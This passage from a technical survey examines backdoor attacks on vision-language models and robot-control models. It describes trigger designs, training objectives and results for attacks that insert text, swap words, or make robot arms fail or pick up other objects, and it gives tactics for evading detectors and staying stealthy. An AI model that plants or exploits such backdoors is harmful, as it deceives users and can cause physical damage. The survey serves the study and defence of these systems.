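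Feng and colleagues had assumed a fixed trigger that works on every image, and warned that DECREE "may fail" on triggers spread over the whole picture or on stealthier attacks. They measured its accuracy of 98% to 99% on a set of attacks that mostly left the same trace. A value above 0.1 means only that one particular search found no small trigger, so the encoder could still be compromised. Attackers can also train against a published detector. Future detectors could look for other traces, but an attacker who knew which ones could presumably add another term to the training objective to hide them.

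### A text backdoor that an image can activate

In BadVision, the attacker plants the backdoor in the image encoder and activates it with an image. A backdoor can also be planted through one modality and activated through another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Under the Skin* that an altered image can activate a backdoor planted entirely through text. They call this backdoor infection.

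Suppose someone has trained a model to refuse every request that contains the word "BadMagic". The language model turns that word into one or more vectors before processing it. It also receives the vectors that the adapter makes from the picture, in the same sequence. Its self-attention, the mechanism that relates the items in a sequence to one another, handles them all in the same way. If part of a picture produces a vector close enough to the one for "BadMagic", the model may refuse although the word appears nowhere. The attacker therefore looks for an alteration δ that solves

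maximise similarity( A(E(x + δ)), τ ), subject to a limit on δ,

where τ stands for the trigger's vectors, E for the encoder and A for the adapter. The calculation leaves out the language model, which is by far the largest part. For a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, each step took less than 5% of the computing that a search through the whole model would need.

The attacker has to know the model's weights, the original text trigger and the behaviour that trigger produces, but doesn't change the model. The person who planted the backdoor would know all of this, while an outsider would first have to discover the trigger.

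Wang and colleagues used 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They planted 16 different text backdoors in each model, one per copy, and left the image encoder unchanged. Each backdoor made the model either refuse, insult the user, comply with harmful requests or call every film review negative.

For most of the success rates in the paper, the researchers replaced some of the picture's vectors with the trigger's vectors inside the model instead of altering the image. Someone who can only submit pictures couldn't do this. The researchers then searched for real altered images in eight cases, using 100 photographs per case and at most 500 steps per photograph. The table compares the results of this search with those of the first test, in which they replaced 10% of the picture's vectors.

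| Model and planted behaviour | Success with vectors replaced | Photographs with a working alteration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B, refusal | 83% | 100% |
| InternVL-3 2B, refusal | 89.5% | 83% |
| InternVL-3 1B, insult | 68.5% | 48% |
| InternVL-3 8B, refusal | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma-3 4B, refusal | 100% | 4% |
| Gemma-3 4B, insult | 100% | none |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, insult | 100% | none |
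| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B, insult | 79% | none |

Replacing the vectors shows that these language models respond to the trigger wherever it comes from. Finding a picture that produces the right vectors is a separate problem, which the search often failed to solve, though a longer search might do better. The attack on LLaVA 13B looks strong, but that model also refused 16% of the photographs that had no trigger.

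A general search through the whole model, which does not use the text trigger, found working images in three of the eight cases. On InternVL-3 1B it outperformed the new method, 71% to 48%. This search is close to an ordinary evasion attack, so some of the altered images may depend little on the planted backdoor.

The paper's claim that infection can raise success rates by up to 330% seems to come from a Gemma-3 4B model. The model's text trigger worked on only 18.5% of photographs, while inserting 20 trigger vectors worked on 80%.

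Infection failed completely on LLaMA-3.2, where the language model accesses the picture's vectors separately through cross-attention, rather than in the same sequence as the words. Replacing up to 90% of these vectors never activated any of the eight backdoors tested, although the text trigger worked every time for three of the backdoors. Keeping the inputs separate might therefore be a useful defence, but this result comes from only one model. Wang and colleagues warn that the design may reduce performance somewhat and that attackers could adapt to it.

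### Why checking one component is not enough

A developer who builds on a BadVision encoder trains only the adapter and the language model. Both parts and all their training data can be free of tampering, so an audit of the developer's own work would find nothing. With infection, the encoder has not been tampered with. Its file still matches the official hash, and a filter that searches prompts for suspicious words would find none, because the question is harmless.

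In the infection study, Wang and colleagues planted their backdoors using text alone. The InternVL-3 14B models trained to refuse did so on only 1% to 2% of text prompts without a trigger. But they refused every request to describe an ordinary photograph, even though neither the text nor the image contained a trigger. A developer who tested only the text side, the part that the training changed, would have missed this failure.

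## Backdoors that change part of an answer

Some attacks change only a phrase or a single word and leave most of the answer correct. By contrast, BadVision makes a model describe an entirely wrong scene, and most of the text backdoors in the infection study replace the whole answer. Anyone who compares such a wholly changed answer with the picture is likely to notice the error.

### One photograph, four captions

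Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog catching a red frisbee in a park, and the attacker's text is an advertisement for an invented museum.

| Model | Caption |
|---|---|
| No attack | a brown dog catches a red frisbee in a park |
| Fixed answer | visit the button museum |
| Inserted text | a brown dog catches a red frisbee in a park near the button museum |
| One word replaced | a brown cat catches a red frisbee in a park |

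The fixed answer is unrelated to the picture, and the model gives it for every triggered picture, so a search of the model's logs for duplicate captions would find it. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, point out that such repetition may lead users to abandon the model.

The third caption keeps all ten words of the honest one and adds a phrase. A reader who checks the ten words against the picture finds each one accurate, and may assume from the phrase that the model recognised a building in the background. But the phrase recurs from caption to caption, so a search for repeated phrases could expose it. Replacing one word leaves no such phrase. The other nine words match the honest caption, and "cat" is a mistake that a model without a backdoor might make. A blind user, or a program that reads only the captions, is even less likely to notice.

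### TrojVLM

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that inserts the attacker's text into the model's answer. The trigger is a small square covering less than 0.8% of the image. The inserted text was the word "banana", a sentence boasting about the attack, or a web address. In the poisoned training examples, this text appears at a random position in an otherwise accurate caption. The attack changes only the adapter and leaves the image encoder and the language model unchanged.

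Training minimises the sum of two terms, L_LM + L_SP:

L_LM = − average of log p( oᵢ | image, prompt, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁ )

L_SP = − average of cos( êᵢ, eᵢ ).

Here oᵢ is the i-th token of the training caption, eᵢ is the language model's vector for that token, and êᵢ is the vector the model predicts for that position. Both averages cover clean and triggered examples.

The first term is the ordinary training objective for language models. It depends only on the probability the model gives to the exact next token, so if the correct word is "dog", "puppy" counts as just as wrong as "spoon". When there is little training data and many of the captions contain the attacker's phrase, training on this term can make the model worse at combining words sensibly. Models trained with the first term alone sometimes repeated the attacker's text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

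The second term, called semantic preservation in the paper, gives partial credit for a word close in meaning to the right one. It compares the prediction with the training caption, including the attacker's text, and doesn't use the image directly, so it helps only if the caption is accurate. The measured benefit was modest. On triggered images from Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs, adding the term raised the CIDEr score by 2 to 6 points, depending on the attacker's text. On questions from the OK-VQA dataset, the gain was at most 1.8 points.

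Lyu and colleagues also studied how the trigger reaches the language model by blanking out all the image information except the 1% that contained the trigger. In their example, the model still produced the attacker's sentence, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt. This suggests that the adapter transmits the trigger fairly independently of the rest of the picture, which would help explain why the model can insert the attacker's text and still describe the scene.

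### VLOOD

The TrojVLM experiments assume that the attacker has the model's training data. VLOOD, introduced in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), instead uses 3,000 image-text pairs from a different public dataset, plus a triggered copy of each. Lyu's 2025 dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes both attacks as working without the model's training data, but only VLOOD was designed to.

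Its objective has four terms and a changing weight λ:

L = (1 − λ)( L_clean + L_keep ) + λ( L_triggered + L_faithful ).

L_clean and L_triggered are the ordinary language-model objective, computed separately on clean and triggered examples.

L_keep holds clean behaviour to the original model's. The attacker keeps an untouched copy of the model, shows both versions the same clean image, and compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token:

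L_keep = average of Σ p_original · log( p_original / p_backdoored ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Comparing against the untouched copy is also the main reason VLOOD does not need the original training data. The attacker could use those data to learn how the model should respond to certain pictures, but can get this from the untouched copy for any picture.

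L_faithful is meant to keep triggered answers true to the image. Let S be the average distance between the predicted vectors and those of the target words, measured by adding up the absolute differences in every dimension. Then

L_faithful = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

Since S is never negative, the term stays between 0.5 and 1. It flattens out at large distances, so it has the most influence on words that are already nearly right. Like the extra term in TrojVLM, it compares the answer with a target text that describes the picture and includes the attacker's phrase.

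The weight changes during training according to

λ ← λ + ( score on clean examples − score on triggered examples ).

If the model is doing better on clean examples, λ rises and training concentrates on triggered ones, and the reverse.

The paper tests the parts separately on Flickr8k:

| Objective | CIDEr, clean images | Attacker's text on clean images | CIDEr, triggered images | Attack success rate |
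|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms only | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| With L_keep | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| With L_faithful | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| With L_keep and L_faithful | 114.1 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| With changing weight | 104.0 | 0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| All three | 115.0 | 0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

Training with the ordinary objective easily plants a backdoor but cannot confine it to triggered images, so the attacker's text also appears in 63% of captions for clean images. Adding L_keep prevents this but also erases the backdoor. Using the changing weight confines the backdoor without erasing it, but makes the clean captions somewhat worse. The full combination restores their quality.

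The case for L_faithful is weaker. Triggered captions scored slightly lower with the full method than with the ordinary objective. In another test, removing L_faithful from the full method lowered the score by 2 points on triggered images and by 11 on clean images, although the term is not computed on clean images. L_faithful may matter mostly because it changes the balance between the two halves of the objective.

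### Captions and answers before and after

Both teams attacked BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, after fine-tuning it on each dataset. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions and, for questions, VQA scores, which measure agreement with human answers. The TrojVLM figures are for the inserted sentence.

| Test | Original | TrojVLM, clean | TrojVLM, triggered | TrojVLM success | VLOOD, clean | VLOOD, triggered | VLOOD success |
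|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k captions | 113.5 | 114.7 | 114.3 | 97.9% | 115.0 | 110.7 | 99.9% |
| Flickr30k captions | about 95 | 96.6 | 99.4 | 99.6% | 93.0 | 90.7 | 99.7% |
| COCO captions | 134.7 | 135.8 | 136.8 | 99.7% | 135.1 | 122.1 | 99.8% |
| OK-VQA questions | 45.0 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 98.1% | 39.4 | 43.1 | 97.7% |
| VQAv2 questions | 66.1 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 99.6% | 60.9 | 56.6 | 98.3% |

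TrojVLM's captions for clean images scored slightly higher than the original model's. Backdoor training started from the finished model, so the attacked version received extra training on the same kind of data. A clean model with the same extra training would have been a fairer comparison.

VLOOD preserved clean captions well, but it lost 5 to 6 points on clean questions. This is a substantial loss for an attack meant to keep clean behaviour unchanged, and an owner who knew the original score could notice it. TrojVLM, which used the original data, lost at most 1.6 points. The datasets VLOOD used in place of the original data were also fairly similar to it. The caption sets all consist of everyday photographs with short descriptions, and both question sets use COCO photographs. A model fine-tuned on medical scans would be a harder test.

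Both teams removed the attacker's text before scoring the triggered captions, so the scores measure how well the rest of the caption describes the picture, not whether a reader would notice the addition. VLOOD's text was "bad model with backdoor injection", which readers would easily notice. A real attacker would choose a phrase that fits the sentence better, but neither paper tests whether people notice such a phrase.

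Some cruder attacks also left the rest of the caption intact. An adapted version of BadNets scored 109.6 on triggered Flickr8k images, close to VLOOD's 110.7. GPT-4 judged 90% of the BadNets captions and 92% of VLOOD's to be similar in meaning to the original model's. VLOOD's advantage on this dataset was mainly on clean images, where it scored 115.0 and BadNets scored 50.0. Two other attacks, whose triggers cover the whole picture, scored about 7 on triggered images because their captions had almost nothing to do with the photograph.

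These are all the attackers' own measurements. The section on measuring stealth covers losses of clean performance that others have found.

### BadToken and single words

Lyu and colleagues insert the attacker's text at random positions in the answer, which Yuan and colleagues criticise because it can still break up a sentence. Yuan and colleagues' attack, BadToken, has two forms. Token addition puts a chosen text at a fixed place in the answer, such as the end. Token substitution replaces one chosen word with another. If the word to be replaced would not have appeared in the answer, the model is supposed to answer normally even when the trigger is present. For example, a backdoor that replaces "dog" with "cat" should not change the answer for a triggered photograph of a bus.

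BadToken minimises

L = α · L_backdoor + (1 − α) · L_clean + β · L_embedding,

where α and β set the balance. For substitution, L_backdoor trains the model on two sets of triggered images. In one set the honest description contains the chosen word, and the training text has it replaced. In the other set the text stays as it was, which teaches the model to leave unrelated pictures alone. L_clean trains the model to give the original model's own descriptions of untriggered images, so BadToken doesn't need the original captions either. L_embedding rewards the altered encoder and adapter for giving clean images nearly the same vectors as before.

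The last term is there because BadToken also changes the image encoder. When the researchers froze the encoder, substitution succeeded 26% of the time instead of 98%. Removing L_embedding lowered the score on clean inputs from 5.6 to 1.4 on BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference text. Without L_clean, the replacement word appeared in 90% of clean test cases.

The trigger is a logo in the corner of the picture. It is visible but unlikely to arouse suspicion, and only the change to the output is hidden. On LLaVA's captions, substitution succeeded 97.4% of the time on average and addition 99.6%. Average BLEU on clean images fell from 5.96 to 5.32 for substitution and barely changed for addition. The BLEU scores are low because the reference texts were long descriptions by GPT-4o.

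BadToken was much weaker on questions, with success rates of 65.2% for substitution and 28.2% for addition. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to short answers. A model that would normally reply "two" has little room for an extra sentence, and a reader would notice one immediately.

The rest of the answer also changed more than the attack's design implies. For the dog-to-cat attack, Yuan and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.76 between a model's answers with and without the trigger, compared with 0.92 when they left out the backdoor term, so the trigger probably changed more than one word in many captions. In a published example of token addition, the clean model described sliced carrots on a cutting board, but two of the five backdoored versions described an orange, which was not part of the attack.

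### A mismatch between image and question

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) introduced BadSem, an attack that hides the input instead of the output. Its trigger is a mismatch between the picture and the question. When asked "What color tie is the cat wearing?" about a photograph of a cat in a green tie, the backdoored model answers "green". When asked what color tie the dog is wearing in the same photograph, it produces a fixed, unrelated word. A model without the backdoor still answers "green" to the second question.

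A filter that examines the photograph and the question separately will find nothing, because neither contains anything foreign. The attacker only supplies training data and needs no access to the model. To create mismatches between the two inputs, the researchers changed a colour or object in the question or edited the picture, then kept the cases that at least two of three other models confirmed.

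Zhong and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 11 billion parameters, adding 5 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Mismatches made by editing the question succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, and those made by editing the picture 91% to 99%. They tried several mismatches on each image-question pair and counted a success if any worked, which inflates these rates. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

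The harder requirement is keeping the backdoor inactive when a colour or object word matches the picture. With less poisoned data, false activation rates were at most 1.1% for objects but reached 6.8% for colours in LLaVA. LLaVA's accuracy on questions whose colour word matched the picture also fell, from 62.2% to 57.8%. Adding ordinary questions about colours to the training data reduced the problem.

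BadSem's trigger is unusual because users can produce it by accident. Zhong and colleagues cite a child who calls every tablet an iPad and a colour-blind person who names the wrong colour. The attacker therefore does not have to alter anything at the time of use, but the backdoor is also more likely to be discovered, since the unrelated answer is conspicuous. POPE's questions about absent objects would probably trigger the object version too.

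### A trigger in the image's frequencies

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, September 2026) is designed to hide the attack in both the input and the output. As in TrojVLM, it inserts text into an otherwise accurate answer. It also uses the same kind of meaning-preserving term and changes only the adapter.

The trigger relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness or colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude A, its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The phases carry most of the information about shapes and positions. FreqDoor leaves them alone and mixes in some amplitudes from a second picture:

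A_new = (1 − M) · A_clean + M · [ (1 − α) · A_clean + α · A_source ].

The mask M selects the frequencies to change, and α sets the strength of the mixture. Converting the result back gives the same scene with a faint alteration across the whole picture.

| Test | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k captions | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| COCO captions | 89.3% | 83.6% | 54.5% |
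| VQAv2 questions | 99.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| OK-VQA questions | 98.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

The attack is less reliable than VLOOD on COCO, especially with LLaVA. Prodhan and colleagues suggest that this is because COCO's pictures and captions are more varied. JPEG compression cut the success rate on Flickr8k to between 53% and 64%.

With the attacker's text removed, triggered answers stayed fairly close to clean ones. On Flickr8k, BLIP-2's ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a human caption, fell from 0.569 to 0.542. Its VQAv2 score was 56.1 on clean images and 56.0 on triggered ones.

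The paper's figures leave some doubt about its claim that the trigger is imperceptible. At the default strength, triggered images had an SSIM of about 0.90, and the reported noise level corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels per pixel value. BadVision's trigger never changes a pixel value by more than 8 levels, but the two triggers are not directly comparable because gradual changes are harder to see than speckle. The researchers did not ask people to look for the trigger. A fainter version, with an SSIM of 0.93, worked only 20% to 32% of the time.

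Prodhan and colleagues compare the backdoored models' scores on clean and triggered images, but give no scores for the same models before the attack. Their results show that the trigger does little further harm to an answer, but not how much harm the backdoor training had already done.

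## Backdoors in models that control robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Engineers build these models on top of vision-language models, so a backdoor can get in by much the same routes, but it causes a wrong movement instead of a wrong sentence. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors while a robot is running, demonstrates one on a physical arm. The robot was told to pick up a carrot and place it in a pot, and it did. When an eggplant was in view, it instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the centre of the table.

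### From pictures to movements

The robots in the studies below are mostly single arms with a gripper. At each step, a typical model outputs seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, g).

The first three numbers move the gripper, the next three turn it, and g opens or closes it. OpenVLA, the open model that researchers attack most often, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts a word. Newer models such as π0 produce continuous numbers for several steps at once. They start from random noise and gradually turn it into a movement, much as a diffusion model makes a picture. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model predicts again. Putting a bowl on a plate can take a few hundred steps.

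There is usually no single correct movement for a robot to make. It can reach for a bowl from the left or the right, and the model may correct a small error at the next step, though small errors can also add up until the gripper misses. Researchers therefore measure clean performance by task success, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes its task with no trigger present. An attacked model meets the first condition for a backdoor if it finishes about as many of these tasks as an unattacked one.

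Most of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. Its four commonly used suites have ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where objects are, the Object suite varies what they are, and the Goal suite varies what the robot should do with them. The Long suite has tasks with several stages.

### How BadVLA works

In May 2025, *BadVLA* presented its attack as the first backdoor designed for models that control robots. The attacker controls the training, as a company would if a customer paid it to train a robot's model. The training has two stages.

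The first stage changes only the perception module, which turns the camera image into vectors. Let E be the original module, E′ the attacked copy and T(x) the input with the trigger added. Training minimises

L = average of ‖E′(x) − E(x)‖² − α · average of ‖E′(T(x)) − E′(x)‖².

The first term keeps the vectors for clean inputs where they were. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the vectors for triggered inputs away from the clean ones, with a strength set by α. This stage reduced the average similarity between vectors with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21.

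In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model only on clean demonstrations. When the trigger later appears, the rest of the model receives vectors unlike any in its training, and the arm moves incorrectly. Unlike BadVision, which pulled triggered pictures towards a chosen scene, BadVLA only pushes them away from normal ones, so the attacker never has to demonstrate a wrong movement.

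Both stages are necessary. Without the second stage, the robot finished no tasks, whether or not the trigger was present. Without the term that preserves clean vectors, the average clean success rate fell to 74%.

### BadVLA's results in simulation

The main tests used OpenVLA and three triggers: a patch of pixels, a red mug and a red stick.

| Trigger and suite | Unattacked, clean | BadVLA, clean | BadVLA, triggered | Reported attack success |
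|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Spatial | 95.0% | 96.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Patch, Object | 98.3% | 96.7% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Patch, Goal | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0% | 96.6% |
| Patch, Long | 96.7% | 95.0% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Mug, Spatial | 96.7% | 95.0% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Mug, Object | 98.3% | 100% | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| Mug, Goal | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0% | 96.6% |
| Mug, Long | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Stick, Spatial | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0% | 98.2% |
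| Stick, Object | 96.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Stick, Goal | 98.3% | 93.3% | 0% | 94.9% |
| Stick, Long | 96.7% | 93.3% | 5.0% | 91.5% |

The middle three columns give the share of tasks finished. The unattacked model finished 93% to 98% of them with the trigger in the scene, so the mug and the stick were not causing failures just by obstructing the robot.

The last column is not an attack success rate in the sense used so far. *BadVLA* multiplies two ratios, one for how far success falls when the trigger is present and one for how much clean success survives:

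reported rate = (1 − triggered success / unattacked triggered success) × (clean success / unattacked clean success),

with a cap of 100%. In ten of the twelve rows the robot never finished a triggered task, so any shortfall from 100% comes from lost clean success. The plain failure rate with the trigger was 100% in those rows and 95% in the other two.

The paper does not state the number of trials, but every success rate in the table is a multiple of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 attempts per figure, or six per task. If so, 95% means 57 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 98%. Zero successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The trigger's effect is far too large to be chance. The evidence that clean performance survived is weaker, because a drop from 98.3% to 95.0% would be only two more failures in 60 attempts. Averaged over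 all twelve rows, clean success fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. This drop could be chance, but a real loss of two or three points could produce a similar result.

A smaller test on another model, SpatialVLA, provides even weaker evidence. Its rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten attempts. On one of the three tasks, the success rate on clean inputs fell from 80% to 70%.

The paper calls the mug and the stick physical triggers, but they were tested in a simulator. It also reports that models poisoned with two simpler methods completed no tasks, even on clean inputs. This probably reflects how the comparison was set up, since later researchers planted backdoors with ordinary poisoned demonstrations and kept much of the performance on clean inputs.

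### Making the robot do a chosen task

BadVLA counts any departure from the task as a success. Because any failure serves the attacker, this is close to an availability attack, like the triggered refusals described earlier. It is also hard to score fairly because, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AttackVLA*, imperfect models would sometimes fail anyway.

A November 2025 paper compared existing attacks on three models and found that they mostly made the robot fail or freeze. It then introduced BackdoorVLA, an attack that makes the robot carry out a particular sequence of actions. The attacker replaces some of the training demonstrations with ones in which the scene contains an extra object, the instruction contains an odd word, and the robot performs a different task. Ordinary training on this mixture then plants the backdoor.

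At a poisoning rate of 4%, BackdoorVLA made the robot carry out the attacker's chosen sequence in 75% of triggered attempts on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast, an average of 58.4%. BadVLA made the same three models fail 98% to 100% of the time. Much of the gap arises because BadVLA only has to make the robot fail, while BackdoorVLA has to produce a specific sequence. SpatialVLA with the BackdoorVLA backdoor finished only 19% of clean tasks in the Long suite, so a trigger that did nothing would have scored 81% there if any failure counted. The real trigger produced the chosen sequence in only 21% of attempts.

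In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate to 1% in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, or five of 500 demonstrations in their Spatial test. The trigger was a cup. An attack counted as successful only if the robot ignored its instruction, picked up the cup and set it on a plate, and the cup then stayed still there for several steps.

With OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, the attack reached 86.4% target success and 95.2% clean success in the Spatial suite. Each figure comes from 500 simulated attempts, so the margins of error are about 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively. This was one of the best results among 16 combinations of model and suite, where target success averaged 78.2% and ranged from 64% to 87%. Clean success averaged 3.8 points lower than for unattacked models, but the unattacked figures come from published evaluations that may have used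 different conditions.

The attack compensates in two ways for having only five poisoned demonstrations. Before training, the attacker adjusts the cup's texture, size and position in simulation until it strongly attracts the unmodified model's attention. During training, clean and poisoned demonstrations update separate sets of added weights, so the clean majority does not overwrite what the model learns from the poisoned few. The attacker then merges all the weights into one model. Without the adjusted cup, target success was 20.4%.

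The 1% figure is weak evidence of what someone could do by only slipping a few demonstrations into a shared dataset, because the attacker here also has the model's weights and runs the training. Two older attacks that used ordinary mixed training averaged about 15% target success at the same poisoning rate. But with the adjusted cup and a single shared set of added weights, target success in the Spatial suite was 68.8% and clean success was 89.2%, so an attacker with less control might still do fairly well.

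Huang and colleagues also measured how often the robot failed its original task, but this figure can be misleading because a robot can fail without reaching the attacker's goal. On OpenVLA-OFT in the Goal suite, the older attack GoBA made the robot fail 94.2% of tasks but reach the attacker's goal in only 35.6%. The new attack made it fail 96.2% and reach the goal in 79.4%. In the Spatial suite, the robot approached the cup in nearly all of GoBA's runs, but in many of the runs where it lifted the cup, it never released it properly. When the researchers retested BadVLA, the robot failed 67% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model. Even without an attack, OpenVLA failed 32% of the time when the trigger object was present.

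### Choosing how the robot fails

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) lets the attacker choose how the robot fails. The gripper can close too early, grasp slightly to one side of the object, open too early, or release the object in the wrong place. One model holds all four behaviours, and a different innocuous phrase at the start of the instruction triggers each one. A robot that closes its gripper a few centimetres too soon looks clumsy, so its owner may not suspect an attack.

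Such a failure is hard to teach because nearly all of the demonstration is normal. In one example, the attacker changed only 23 consecutive actions. A model trained on the whole sequence can lower its error by getting the normal part right and ignoring the phrase. TrapVLA therefore also trains on the difference between the two predictions,

Δâ = F(x with the phrase) − F(x).

During the short stretch where the failure happens, training pulls this difference towards the one the attacker wants, and it keeps the difference close to zero everywhere else.

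Liu and colleagues score the attack by where the gripper is when it first closes or opens. Let d be its position at that moment relative to the object or destination, and Δ the offset that the attacker chose. An attempt counts if

‖d − Δ‖₁ < 0.03,

where the limit is presumably 3 centimetres, summed over the three directions. By this test, the attack on OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 87% to 99% of the time across the four failures and four suites. Clean success was 92% to 99%, compared with 95% to 98% for unattacked models. On π0.5, a successor of π0, the attack was nearly as reliable, but clean success fell by 4 to 9 points.

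### Everyday objects as triggers

An object makes a convenient trigger because the attacker, or an unwitting visitor, only has to put it where the camera can see it. But a common object, such as a red mug in a kitchen, would set off the backdoor so often that people would soon notice it. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried more specific conditions, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a person in the background wearing a watch.

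FlowHijack targets π0, which produces a movement by gradually turning noise into one. It trains the model to start this process in the wrong direction when the trigger is present. The attack leaves the later part of the process mostly unchanged, and that part still makes the movement smooth. In one version the arm locks into a fixed pose, and in another every movement is slightly off, so the gripper misses. The table gives ranges over the four LIBERO suites for the second version and for BadVLA, as An and colleagues adapted it to π0. In these results, any failure counts as a successful attack.

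| Trigger | BadVLA, attack success | FlowHijack, attack success | FlowHijack, clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 95–100% | 87–96% | 80–98% |
| State of an object | 11–69% | 64–100% | 83–99% |
| Something in the background | 12–71% | 67–100% | 82–97% |

The unattacked model's success rate without a trigger was 85% to 99%. An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA does poorly with the subtler triggers because a vision model has learned to give an upside-down cup and an upright one similar vectors, which are hard to push apart. This is plausible, but BadVLA was not designed for π0, so the comparison may understate how well it works.

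The upside-down cup triggered the backdoor more than 95% of the time in three different places. With the cup upright or on its side, the robot failed about 10% of the time. The unattacked model failed 4% of the time in the same suite, so the backdoor may occasionally activate by mistake.

The researchers avoided triggers in the instruction because wording seemed to have little effect on π0. The model put the bowl on the plate even when they deleted the word "bowl". But they tested this on a clean model, and training can make a model respond to a word. When Li and colleagues compared triggers for BackdoorVLA, a word alone succeeded 67% of the time on average, an object alone 46%, and both together 58%.

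Retraining on clean demonstrations weakens these backdoors without reliably removing them. BadVLA still scored 71% to 100% by its own measure after fine-tuning on a different suite. FlowHijack's fixed-pose version fell from 100% to 68% in the Goal suite after 10,000 further training steps. The 1% attack fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but clean success dropped by 5 points, so part of the attack's decline may have occurred because the robot became less capable overall.

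### Tests on physical robots

Three of the studies give success rates for backdoored models on real arms:

| Study | Trials | Unattacked, clean success | Attacked, clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 200 | not in the main paper | 60% | 50%, chosen task |
| Liu and colleagues, eggplant | 30 per condition | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93–100%, chosen failure |
| Liu and colleagues, cup | 30 per condition | 100% | 100% | 97–100%, chosen failure |
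| Huang and colleagues | 80 per condition | 62.5% | 60% | 57.5%, chosen task |

TrapVLA probably did best because making a gripper close in the wrong place takes only one badly timed action, whereas moving a cup to a plate takes a long series of good ones. Its trigger is also text, so lighting and camera noise cannot obscure it.

Huang and colleagues used two poisoned demonstrations for each task alongside 200 clean ones. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 attempts (57.5%), compared with an average of 80% for the same model in simulation. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 40% to 70%, over 20 attempts each. The robot failed its instructed task in 72 of the 80 attempts. In clean attempts, the unattacked model succeeded in 50 of 80 and the attacked one in 48, but with so few attempts the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 10 percentage points. Because the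 unattacked model also failed in 30 of 80 clean attempts, the robot's owner would have little reason to suspect a backdoor after another failure.

### A perfect clean score

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) studied backdoors that the attacker can suppress. They report that their two attacks succeeded 63% to 71% of the time and that the backdoored models performed perfectly on clean tasks. One anomaly detector flagged 1% to 18% of the triggered inputs, compared with 96% to 98% for an earlier attack.

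The researchers checked whether the model's next action matched the attacker's on 100 camera frames without a trigger. It never did, so the false activation rate was 0%, but this perfect score does not measure task success. The same models completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks, about the same as models with other backdoors. The attack success rate also measures the next action on single frames, not a completed movement. Two other detectors caught both attacks in these tests, so the low detection rate on one detector is weak evidence that the attacks are hard to find. A demonstration on a physical arm followed a script and did not use a poisoned model.

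### What task success misses

A robot may get the same task-success score whether it sets a glass down gently or hard enough to crack it. Its score may also stay the same if it takes twice as long or swings its arm close to someone's face. An attacker could exploit this with a backdoor that makes the robot do damage while still completing every task, so its success rate would look normal even with the trigger present. None of the attacks described here works this way, since they all make the robot fail the task or do something else instead.

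Some studies examine movement more closely. *BadVLA* plots the gripper's path in several runs. The triggered paths begin normally and gradually drift off, but the paper does not quantify the deviation. TrapVLA's measure covers the gripper's position at only one moment.

An and colleagues compared speed. An extra term in FlowHijack's training objective makes triggered movements about as fast as normal ones:

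L_speed = average of | ‖v(triggered)‖ − ‖v(clean)‖ |,

where v is the direction and strength of each step from noise to movement. On one task, the attack without this term produced bursts about three times the normal peak speed, which a simple speed limit would catch. With it, the speeds stayed close to normal. The plotted values, with a normal peak of 6 to 7 metres per second, are implausibly high for a tabletop arm, so the unit is probably wrong, but the comparison may still hold.

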